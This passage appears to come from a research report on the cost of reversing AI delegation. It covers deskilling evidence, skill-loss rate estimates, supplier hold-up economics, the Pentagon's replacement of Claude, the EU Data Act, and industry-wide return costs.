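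Hysteresis also occurs without proportional growth. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* models a single person who can gain skill through practice from any level, and who relies on a tool much more once their skill drops below a certain point. A well-trained user keeps their skill until the tool is available about 87% of the time, then loses nearly all of it. They recover only when availability falls below about 38%. Both types of equation therefore produce two stable states and a return threshold well below the adoption threshold. In these models, skill loss is permanent after people stop using AI only if learning depends on existing skill and there is no way to start again.

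*Competitive and Complementary Tools* does describe one absorbing state, but it has a different source. When goals are uncertain and the tool is better at resolving them, the tool comes to set the goals. The paper argues that people cannot take that role back because they would have to learn a model that is too large for them. This assumes that setting goals requires understanding everything the tool understands, which is doubtful, since an insurer's directors set goals for actuaries whose mathematics they could not reproduce.

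Evidence on learning suggests where each equation applies, though it does not settle which is right. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), most learning curves rise fastest at the start and then flatten, as they do when practice adds skill from any level. Proportional growth produces S-shaped curves, which also occur, though sometimes only because a test marks each attempt as right or wrong. Learning to ride a bicycle with reversed steering is a clearer case of a slow start. In *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle and a case series*, an S-shaped curve fitted riders' progress with a typical error of 1.30 metres, compared with 2.25 metres for a curve without the slow start.

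Those riders were learning something new. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* notes that people usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, although the paper studies an exception, an automatic form of movement correction. A model in which practice works from any skill level is therefore probably more accurate for adjusters who once did the job. Proportional growth is more plausible for a profession whose experts have all retired, since beginners have nobody to learn from. A modeller looking several decades ahead may need to switch to proportional growth as the last trained generation leaves.

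## Measuring how fast skills are lost and regained

The models in the last two sections depend on how fast people lose a skill while AI does the work and how fast they regain it with practice. Lambiotte recommends measuring both rates. Researchers have produced a few rough estimates of the rate of loss, but nobody appears to have measured how fast people regain a skill they lost by relying on AI.

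### Experts who used AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians do worse without AI after getting used to it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and the centres used it on some days but not others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, having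 each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop may have other causes. The number of colonoscopies almost doubled after AI arrived, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took patients from the waiting list instead. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and there are no data on how long they looked. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published criticisms, including that the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly. That number did fall by a fifth, about as much as the headline measure, and narrowly missed significance, so this criticism is weaker than it sounds. Detection of advanced adenomas, however, hardly changed.

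*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies done by thirteen Norwegian doctors, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three phases, and the seven less experienced doctors in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between those phases was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely.

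The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would mean that skills recover quickly. But AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians even while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also treats the last phase as a single block, which would hide a dip in the first few weeks.

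*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a natural experiment in which 36,000 GitHub users had to work without ChatGPT. Experienced developers were about as productive overall, though a little slower at simple tasks such as debugging, and less experienced ones produced more and better code. This suggests that short interruptions do little harm to productivity, but it doesn't show what the developers could have done had they never used ChatGPT.

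### People who never learned the skill

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, losing a skill one already has, from never-skilling, failing to learn a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. The adjusters the insurer keeps are at risk of deskilling, and later hires are at risk of never-skilling. Most experiments on AI and skill measure never-skilling.

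In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to use an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 17% lower. Because the library was new to them, the lower score reflects weaker learning rather than forgetting. How they used AI seemed to matter a lot. Average scores were 65% to 86% for three patterns of use that kept people thinking, such as asking for explanations, and 24% to 39% for three more passive patterns. However, people chose their own pattern, so the stronger programmers may have chosen the better ones.

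Results for students also vary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several trials. In one, about 1,000 school pupils practised mathematics, and those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did not score detectably lower. In another trial, with 120 participants, unrestricted chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a third, with 211 participants, access to an assistant instead raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In a trial with 117 essay writers, those using ChatGPT wrote better essays but learned no more or less than the others.

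*The enrichment paradox* converts the 17% exam deficit into a forgetting rate of 0.047 per session. This is a mistake, because the deficit is measured against other pupils who practised without AI, and the AI group may simply have learned less. A modeller can use such a result to set how fast people learn while using AI, but not how fast they forget.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, come closer to testing an existing skill, since their participants could already do simple fractions. The better controlled of their two fraction experiments had a final sample of 585 people. One group solved 11 problems with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning and solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Those who had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%. But the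 whole session took about 15 minutes. If the gap between the groups were skill lost at a constant rate, 24 hours of AI use would implausibly erase more than 99% of someone's knowledge of fractions. The AI users had probably practised less and stopped trying sooner, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers.

### Pilots, drivers and surgeons

Older automation has been studied for longer, but the research gives few usable rates of skill loss or recovery. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and were tested again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they became significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

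Casner and colleagues then tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and found much the same split. Only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off, yet the pilots' manual control was mostly intact. They had more frequent and more serious problems with cognitive tasks, such as navigating without the flight computer. Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study shows which skills last better but not how fast they are lost. An adjuster's work is mostly remembering procedures and noticing that something is wrong, so it relies on the skills that fade faster.

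Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. If inattention is the cause, the rate of skill loss depends partly on how people supervise the system, so a single rate will not suit every workplace.

*The enrichment paradox* cites a three-year study of satellite navigation in which heavier use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory (a correlation of −0.68). The paper treats this as a decline of about 30%. But a correlation measures how closely two things move together, so a tiny decline could produce the same figure.

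*Surgical Skill Decay as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Olszewska, Guzel and colleagues, 2024) compared 148 gallbladder operations by the same teams in Warsaw, before and after a 27-month period when the pandemic cut the department's operations to less than half the usual number. The average operation went from 102 to 120 minutes, although the later cases were easier. Specialists slowed down about as much as trainees. Complications did not increase significantly. The study did not follow the surgeons as they got back into practice.

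### Evidence on relearning

The best measurements of loss and recovery in the same people come from a study that did not involve AI. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students had kept 76% of the speed they had gained (interval 60% to 86%), 68% of the reduction in errors and 60% of the improvement in quality. When they tried again after a five-minute break, their speed was back to its level at the end of the course, but the quality of their work was still lower than it had been then.

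The students regained speed much faster than they had first acquired it. They had lost about a quarter of their original gain, which would have taken two hours of the course to acquire at a steady pace, and they recovered it after one attempt of about 34 minutes. This comparison probably overstates how fast they relearned. They had a warm-up before the earlier tests but not before the one a year later, so they may never have lost some of the speed they seemed to relearn.

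Psychologists call faster relearning "savings". In experiments where people learn to steer a cursor that moves at an angle to their hand, *Visuomotor adaptation across the lifespan* found savings in every age group. However, *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* found savings only in the part of the adaptation that fades quickly. The part that lasts came back no faster than before, and perhaps slightly slower. People make these adjustments within minutes, and the task is very different from judging whether a claim is fraudulent.

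Professionals who have been away from practice for years can need substantial retraining. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* cites an American study of doctors entering a return-to-practice programme, in which 24% were competent with little or no retraining and 69% needed a structured course. Older doctors and those with longer absences did worse. Doctors who join such a programme may have lost more skill than most, but it would still be hard to defend a model in which everyone recovers within weeks.

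### Turning a result into an annual rate

With Lambiotte's constant loss rate f, a fraction e^(−ft) of a skill is left after t years of relying on AI, so

f = −(1/t) ln(skill after ÷ skill before)

In the Polish study, the detection rate after AI arrived was 0.787 times the earlier rate. If that decline took a quarter of a year, the rate of skill loss is f = −4 ln(0.787), or about 0.96 a year, which would leave 38% of the skill after one year. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumptions.

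| Assumption | Annual loss rate (f) | Skill left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of exposure, skill proportional to detection rate | 0.96 | 38% |
| The same, at each end of the 95% interval | 0.23 to 1.7 | 79% to 19% |
| Two months of exposure | 1.4 | 24% |
| A doctor with no skill would still find adenomas in 15% of patients | 2.4 | 9% |
| A one-off drop, complete within three months | no constant rate | 79% |

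The interval in the second row is too narrow because it treats the procedures as independent, although the same 19 doctors did them all. Two months is probably a better estimate of exposure than three, because the average procedure took place partway through the second period. The 15% is invented, but some such figure is necessary because even a poor endoscopist finds some lesions. The doctors also did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI throughout the second period, so the rate of skill loss under complete reliance could be even higher.

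The last row makes the biggest difference to a long-run model, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule it out. There is some reason to favour it, because the same formula gives a loss of only 0.27 a year (interval 0.15 to 0.51) for the medical students' speed, and it would be odd if veterans who still practised several times a week forgot faster than beginners who had stopped altogether. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused, and lapses of attention can appear quickly without growing worse every year.

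A rate of 0.96 a year is about 0.018 a week, less than a tenth of Lambiotte's default if the time unit is a week. If skills erode that slowly, a temporary advantage for AI would presumably have to last longer than in Lambiotte's simulations to keep people using AI. Until better data are available, a modeller should try values of f from zero, which is consistent with the Norwegian results, up to about 2.4 a year, and report which conclusions hold across that range.

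The recovery rate g needs at least two unaided tests after people stop using AI. If practice closes the gap to full skill at a constant rate, then

g = −(1/t) ln(later gap ÷ earlier gap)

The medical students' shortfall in quality fell from two points to one in a single attempt, so the recovery rate g is ln 2, or about 0.7 per attempt. For recovery, t is best measured by the amount of practice, not calendar time, because someone who goes back to unaided work one day a week will recover more slowly than someone who does it full-time.

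### Losses that individual rates miss

These studies follow only people who stayed. Budzyń and colleagues excluded doctors who did not work in both periods, and Pedersen and colleagues analysed only those who took part in all three phases. This is sensible for measuring individual skill, but it leaves out much of what an organisation loses.

Suppose the insurer has 100 adjusters when it delegates, 15% of those remaining leave each year, and it replaces none of them. After five years it has 44. Even if each of them could regain full skill within a month, the team could handle only 44% of its old workload. The insurer would have to train 56 people from scratch, and only the 44 remaining adjusters could teach them, while also processing claims. A model therefore needs to track the number of trained people separately from each person's skill, as Catrinescu's does for senior staff.

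The supply of newcomers can shrink too. Fan cites early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that one coding school closed because, according to its co-founder, AI had made the business unviable. Enrolment at another school, Epicodus, fell by more than 75% in a year, though the school did not publicly blame AI. Whether AI was the cause matters for predicting further closures, but a closed school cannot retrain anyone in either case.

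### A study that would settle the recovery rate

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the difference between how well people decide once assistance is removed and how well they would have decided had they never received it. A negative value means deskilling. Tracking this effect after AI is withdrawn would show how fast skills recover.

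For claims adjusters, a trial could work as follows.

1. Recruit experienced adjusters and test them without AI. Then randomly assign whole offices either to delegate their claims to AI or to carry on without it. The second group shows how skills would have changed anyway.
2. Return some of the AI offices to unaided work after three months, others after a year and the rest after two. Different lengths of exposure would distinguish a one-off drop from a continuing loss, and would show how the cost of return grows with time.
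3. Test everyone without AI 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 weeks after each return, and record how many claims they have handled in between. Include those who leave, so that the results cover the team as well as the individuals.
4. Train a group of beginners without AI over the same weeks. Fitting separate learning rates to the two groups, much as *Unlearning versus savings in visuomotor adaptation* does for people's first and second attempts, would show how much faster former experts improve.

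The tests should use old claims whose correct outcomes the insurer knows, with a different but equally difficult set on each date. Results from live work are too noisy. For example, a colonoscopy trial would need about 3,400 procedures per group on every test date to detect a recovery of half the drop seen in the Polish study, and more once differences between doctors are included.

Taking AI away from working professionals is feasible. Pedersen and colleagues did it with endoscopists, and *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study of knowledge workers who went without their chatbots. Firms that reverse an automation project also take AI away from their staff, though without having planned to. They could measure how fast their staff regain skills if they had tested them before delegating.

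## Counting the cost of systems, data and contracts built around AI

The insurer would need more than skilled adjusters to take its claims work back. Three years after delegation, its records may be in a format that only software can use, another tenant may occupy its claims office, and garages may send their repair quotes to an AI agent instead of a person. The insurer paid for many of these changes itself, and it is easy to misjudge how that spending affects a return to human adjusters.

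### Asset specificity and quasi-rents

Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value outside the use or partnership it was made for. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, made it central to his explanation of how firms organise their dealings with each other. An investment can be specific because of its location, its design, the skills people learned while working with it, or its size, if the owner built it for one large customer. A buyer that can choose among many suppliers before it invests may depend on one of them afterwards.

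*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) measures this dependence with the quasi-rent, an asset's value in its present use minus its value in the next best use. Suppose the owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth $1,000 a day elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $3,000 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a lower price, because the owner would rather accept less than move it. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, the first can take at most $2,000 a day of the quasi-rent.

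Economists call this hold-up. One party to a deal exploits the other's specific investment to get better terms, and either party can do it. The press owner could threaten to remove the press just before a newspaper is due. A contract might forbid this, but a newspaper can't wait for a court to enforce it. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. An insurer with thousands of burst-pipe claims to handle is in much the same position as a newspaper.

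Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, added the idea of co-specialised assets, which are worth much more together than apart, such as container ships and container ports. Lorries depend less on containers, because their owners can cheaply convert them to carry other loads.

The insurer's AI system, the records reformatted for it and the payment rules written around it are also co-specialised, meaning that each is worth less without the others. This makes a partial return expensive, because an insurer that gives only water-damage claims back to adjusters has to run two sets of records and keep them consistent. A model that gives each task its own R and adds them up can therefore misstate the cost of returning only some tasks.

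### A worked example

Suppose the insurer spends $10 million on systems built around AI, which would be worth $2 million to anyone else. AI costs $9.5 million a year to run, compared with $10 million for the adjusters. If these costs never change and the discount rate is 5%, the saving of $0.5 million a year is worth $10 million, so the insurer breaks even. The quasi-rent is $10 million minus $2 million, or $8 million.

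This $8 million is a sunk cost, so it is not part of R. If a new human-run system costs $4 million and the insurer can sell the AI systems for $2 million, R is the difference, $2 million.

The sunk $8 million still affects the decision, because keeping AI does not require the insurer to spend it again. The insurer should return when AI's annual running cost exceeds the adjusters' $10 million plus 5% of R. (R is negative if selling the AI systems would bring in more than the human-run system costs.)

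| Resale value of the AI systems | Human-run system | Return when AI's running cost exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Still in place | $9.5m a year |
| $2m | Still in place | $9.9m a year |
| $2m | Must be rebuilt for $4m | $10.1m a year |

The low resale value raises the threshold by $0.4 million a year, and having to buy a human-run system adds another $0.2 million. A board that mistakenly added the sunk $8 million to R would wait until AI cost $10.5 million a year.

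Sunk spending matters more when AI's future advantage is uncertain. If that advantage moves randomly as in the earlier investment model, the insurer should keep AI until it costs about $3.2 million a year more than the adjusters. If the insurer could resell the AI systems for the full $10 million, the threshold would be about $1.9 million. The lower the resale value, the more the insurer loses if it returns to adjusters, regrets it and has to buy the systems again.

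### How much the supplier can charge

The supplier can work out these thresholds too. If no other supplier could do the job, it could raise its fees by almost $0.6 million a year before the insurer would return to a human-run system. At a 5% discount rate, that increase is worth $12 million, which is the $8 million quasi-rent plus the $4 million that the insurer would need for the human-run system.

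Competition sharply reduces the possible fee increase. If the insurer could switch to another supplier for $3 million and pay the same fees as before, its current supplier could raise fees by at most $0.15 million a year. The competitor has the same role as the second publisher in the printing example.

A supplier with good information would raise its price to just below the level at which the insurer would leave. High reversal costs can therefore be expensive even for a firm that never tries to switch back, and an observer might mistake its inaction for satisfaction. Low introductory prices make this danger harder to see. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that US federal agencies could get Claude for $1 per user until 31 October 2026. That price is a poor guide to what an agency would pay after building its systems around the product.

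Klein (2009) notes in *Asset Specificity and Holdups* that the threat of hold-up discourages specific investments, but that firms foresee hold-up and write contracts to prevent it. The insurer could insist on a cap on fees before it spends the $10 million. It could also keep its human-run system in working order, which would lower the fees a sole supplier could charge by up to $0.2 million a year, even if the insurer never used the system. Klein and colleagues predict that firms will keep such standby facilities, and they treat the expense as a loss of efficiency because the facilities would not otherwise be worth having. For AI, that assessment leaves out any benefit to society from being able to return to human-run systems.

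Ownership is another protection. Klein and colleagues expect that the more specific an asset is, the more likely one firm is to own everything that depends on it, although *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* argues that very specific investments can sometimes favour separate ownership. The insurer could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own servers. No supplier could then raise the model's price or withdraw it. This would solve the hold-up problem but would not change R, because the insurer would be no closer to having a claims department.

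### What becomes specific to AI

Some investments tie a firm to one supplier, some tie it to AI in general, and some do both.

| What the firm has built or agreed | Obstructs a change of supplier? | Obstructs a return to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | Yes, if only one supplier's system can use them | Yes, if people cannot read them |
| Agent-to-agent interfaces | Only if one supplier controls them | Yes |
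| Buildings and equipment without places for people | Rarely | Yes |
| Contracts with the AI supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Contracts promising customers machine speed | No | Yes |
| Rules that presume machine speed | No | Yes |

Many AI systems store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. One model generally cannot use another's embeddings, so a new supplier would have to recompute them from the original documents. Adjusters can't read embeddings either. Keeping the originals in order solves most of both problems and is one of the cheapest precautions available.

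**Agent-to-agent interfaces.** Suppose the insurer's AI agent settles repair prices with garages' AI agents. If they all use an open standard, the insurer can replace its own agent quite easily. But if it went back to human adjusters, they would have nobody to call, because the garages no longer employ anyone to discuss prices. Spending money on its own staff would not fix this.

A warehouse with aisles too narrow for people, or a van with no driver's seat, works equally well with any competent AI system but not with human workers. An insurer would need only desks for human claims staff, so the part of R that comes from buildings and equipment is much larger in logistics than in claims.

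**Contracts.** An exit fee belongs in R, because the insurer pays it only if it leaves. A minimum payment reduces what the insurer saves by leaving. Suppose the insurer must pay $3 million of the $9.5 million annual running cost whether or not it uses the system. Returning to adjusters would then save only $6.5 million a year until the contract ends, while the adjusters would cost $10 million. Guaranteeing customers decisions within minutes can also obstruct a return.

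A regulator that sees AI systems settle claims in seconds might require every insurer to answer claims within ten minutes, day or night. Any AI supplier could meet this rule, but human adjusters could meet it only if some of them were always on duty. Since a week has 168 hours, staffing one desk would take about four and a half people working 37.5 hours each. The regulator would probably mean to protect customers and might not notice that the rule had made human claims handling uneconomic.

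Common standards can make AI suppliers interchangeable without making it any easier to take work back from AI. Tewari's modularity parameter, which measures how much of AI's later improvement a deployed system can capture, similarly describes switching between AI models, so it cannot be used in place of R.

### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The US Department of Defense had to replace an AI supplier it had come to depend on. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to Air Force Times. The two sides then fell out over Anthropic's guardrails.

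Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared losing access more than paying a higher price. Anthropic had asked the defence software company Palantir whether the military had used Claude in its January raid on Venezuela. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael worried that the software might refuse a task in the next operation and that the Pentagon was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026). This is a fear of hold-up over how the customer uses the product rather than over money.

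On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), so the plan was to replace one AI supplier with another.

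The deadline moved twice. It was first 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement. A memo of 6 March, obtained by CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*), allowed 180 days, until 2 September. *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September.

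Swapping models was simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but everything around the model took longer.

- **Connections and approvals.** Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security clearance. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
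- **Habits.** Experienced users knew which mistakes Claude tended to make. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, warned in Scientific American that they would go on checking for those while the new model made different ones.
- **Hidden dependence.** Contractors often buy software that relies on other companies' software, so some could not easily tell where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense points out that even an accurate inventory could be a complex job.

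According to Parameter, Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor, estimated that recertifying replacements could take 12 to 18 months. The change went faster. Vincent quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, and that work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting platform, had moved months earlier. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 11 October, less than eight months after the order, Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying that the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact. Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells the ability to switch between models.

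The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the litigation is continuing. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's ruling on the parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases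 since 2018.

Even if Anthropic wins, the department might not return to Claude, which would be an example of hysteresis between suppliers. The department has already paid for replacements, and switching back would involve many of the same costs as switching away.

The case tests replacing a supplier, not returning work to people. The only sign of a return to manual work is Parameter's report that some staff went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel after losing access to Claude. That seems to conflict with Sankar's claim of no operational impact, but it involved only a few tasks and shows little about what a general return would cost.

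Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the work has fallen from 4,000 hours to four. To plan that many strikes every working day without AI, a military would need ten teams of 50 working in parallel. These are a vendor's round numbers, and they measure speed, not how well anyone chose the targets. But if they are roughly right, going back to planning without AI would mean recruiting hundreds of planners or planning far fewer strikes, while changing from Claude to another model required neither.

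Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several models protects the department against the next dispute with a supplier, but it does not preserve the ability to plan without AI.

### What the EU Data Act changes

The EU's Data Act tries to make it cheaper to change supplier. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover cloud services, which probably include most AI systems that a supplier hosts. Customers can be required to give at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for the switch itself.

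Suppose these rules cut the insurer's cost of changing supplier from $3 million to $1 million. Its present supplier could then raise fees by at most $50,000 a year, down from $150,000. The insurer would still go back to adjusters only if AI's running cost passed $10.1 million a year, which would be less likely because competition between suppliers would hold that cost down. The Act therefore weakens hold-up but gives the insurer no more reason to go back.

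One provision helps with a return to human adjusters, who would need the insurer's records, by letting customers move their data to their own servers as well as to another supplier. However, the law generally aims for machine-readable formats, so the insurer might receive a complete export that no adjuster could work from. The insurer also has no right to the supplier's intellectual property. If the supplier tuned a model on the insurer's past decisions, the insurer could take the decisions but probably not the model.

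The Act leaves most of R unchanged. It does not require anyone to keep trained staff, offices or manual procedures, and it does not change rules or customer contracts that assume work is done at machine speed. Penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early remain lawful. Services built mainly to one customer's specifications are exempt from the ban on switching charges, so an insurer with a custom-built claims system gets less protection than one that bought a standard product.

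## Comparing one firm's return with a return by everyone

An insurer that wants to take its claims work back from AI can hire adjusters trained by other insurers. If the whole industry delegated its claims years ago, there may be nobody to hire, because colleges have dropped their claims courses, the instructors have moved to other work, and the most experienced adjusters have retired. R therefore depends on what other firms have done, so multiplying one firm's R by the number of firms gives the wrong cost for an industry.

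One firm's cost of returning can understate or overstate the average cost if every firm returned. An insurer that returns early may do so cheaply by poaching staff from a rival, which then has to pay to train replacements. An insurer that returns when almost everyone uses AI may have to pay for a new training course by itself, although insurers that return later could send their recruits to the same course.

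### A model in which R depends on other firms

Suppose there are 1,000 insurers and a share s of them has delegated claims to AI. In millions of dollars, a return costs each of these insurers

R(s) = 1 + 4s

so the cost is about $1 million when hardly anyone uses AI and $5 million when everyone does. Keeping AI costs each insurer $3 million, the present value of all its future losses from using AI instead of adjusters. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculations ignore interest during the changeover.

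An insurer returns without help if R(s) is less than $3 million, which happens when s is below 0.5. Each return then makes the next one cheaper, so the whole industry returns. At s = 0.9, R(s) is $4.6 million and nobody returns, even though all 900 insurers are losing money by using AI.

If training follows demand, R falls as firms go back. The first of the 900 pays $4.6 million and the last pays about $1 million. With the whole industry counted as 1, the total is the area under R(s):

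∫ (1 + 4s) ds from 0 to 0.9 = 0.9 + 2(0.9)² = 2.52

For 1,000 insurers that is $2.52 billion. Simple multiplication gives quite different answers.

| Method | Cost for 900 insurers |
|---|---|
| 900 × R when 10% of insurers use AI | $1.26bn |
| 900 × R when 90% use AI | $4.14bn |
| Adding up what each insurer pays as R falls | $2.52bn |
| Keeping AI | $2.70bn |

A return by every insurer would save the industry $180 million, but an official who multiplied one insurer's current R by 900 would conclude that it was far too expensive.

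A government could start the process by paying each returning insurer the difference between R and the $3 million it saves, which is 4s − 2. Taking the industry from 0.9 to 0.5 costs

∫ (4s − 2) ds from 0.5 to 0.9 = 0.32

or $320 million for 1,000 insurers. The first insurer gets $1.6 million, the 400th gets almost nothing, and the other 500 go back unaided.

Most of the benefit comes from the last $20 million of spending. A programme that ran out of money after $300 million would bring back 300 insurers, and no others would follow. Another $20 million would bring back the remaining 600. An evaluation halfway through would therefore make the subsidy look like much worse value than it is.

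The insurers could also manage without a subsidy by sharing the cost. Split evenly, the $2.52 billion comes to $2.8 million each, less than the $3 million each would save. But every insurer would rather stay out of the agreement, wait for the others to go back, and then return for about $1 million. The same incentive to wait could stall the subsidy, because the first insurers to return would still pay $3 million each. At a 5% discount rate, waiting costs an insurer about $150,000 a year in continued losses, so waiting is worthwhile if R falls by more than that each year.

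### Competition from firms that keep AI

An insurer that returns alone may also have higher running costs than its rivals, and if it raises premiums to cover them, some customers will leave. Suppose this costs the insurer a further $1 million multiplied by s, the share of the industry using AI, so that the penalty is $0.9 million when s is 0.9. Insurers then return unaided only when s is below 0.4. The subsidy needed to bring s down from 0.9 to the point where insurers return unaided is $625 million, compared with $320 million without the penalty.

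Competition adds little to the industry's total cost of going back, because the business that a returning insurer loses goes to other insurers. This lost business deters each firm from returning alone, but it is a small loss to society and disappears if all firms return together. Kulveit and colleagues cite competitive disadvantage as a reason why the loss of human influence would be hard to reverse. This explains why firms would not go back one at a time, but it is a weaker reason to think that they could not go back together. A full calculation would also have to include any increase in what customers pay after a joint return.

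### When everyone hires at once

R falls smoothly only if training keeps up with demand. If hundreds of insurers advertise for adjusters in the same month, they will bid against each other for the few who remain. We can represent this by adding $2 million × v to each insurer's cost, where v is the share of the industry that returns each year.

| Time taken to go from 0.9 to 0.5 | Subsidy needed |
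|---|---|
| Slow enough to avoid any rush | $320m |
| 4 years | $400m |
| 2 years | $480m |
| 1 year | $640m |

A law that made all 900 insurers return within a year would cost them $4.14 billion, which happens, with the numbers chosen here, to equal 900 times today's R. A full return spread evenly over five years would still cost $2.84 billion, more than the $2.7 billion it would save. Firms can therefore lose money on an otherwise worthwhile joint return if it is rushed.

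Society may lose less than the firms do, because part of the firms' extra cost is higher pay for adjusters, which should also attract more people to train. The rest is a loss to society too, such as claims that badly trained recruits get wrong. Returning slowly also has a cost, because firms that have not yet returned keep losing money on AI.

### Hila's delegation-verification dilemma

The insurers in this model would all return if enough others did. The case is harder when each firm prefers to delegate regardless of what the others do. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes this case as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did.

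Players in Hila's model can either use AI responsibly, checking its work when the stakes require it, or accept whatever gets the job done fastest. The model specifies only the order of the payoffs. The following annual profits for two competing insurers fit that order.

| | Rival checks AI's decisions | Rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer checks | $3m | $1m |
| Insurer doesn't check | $4m | $2m |

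The insurer earns $1 million more by not checking, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so neither checks, and each earns $2 million instead of the $3 million they would earn if both checked.

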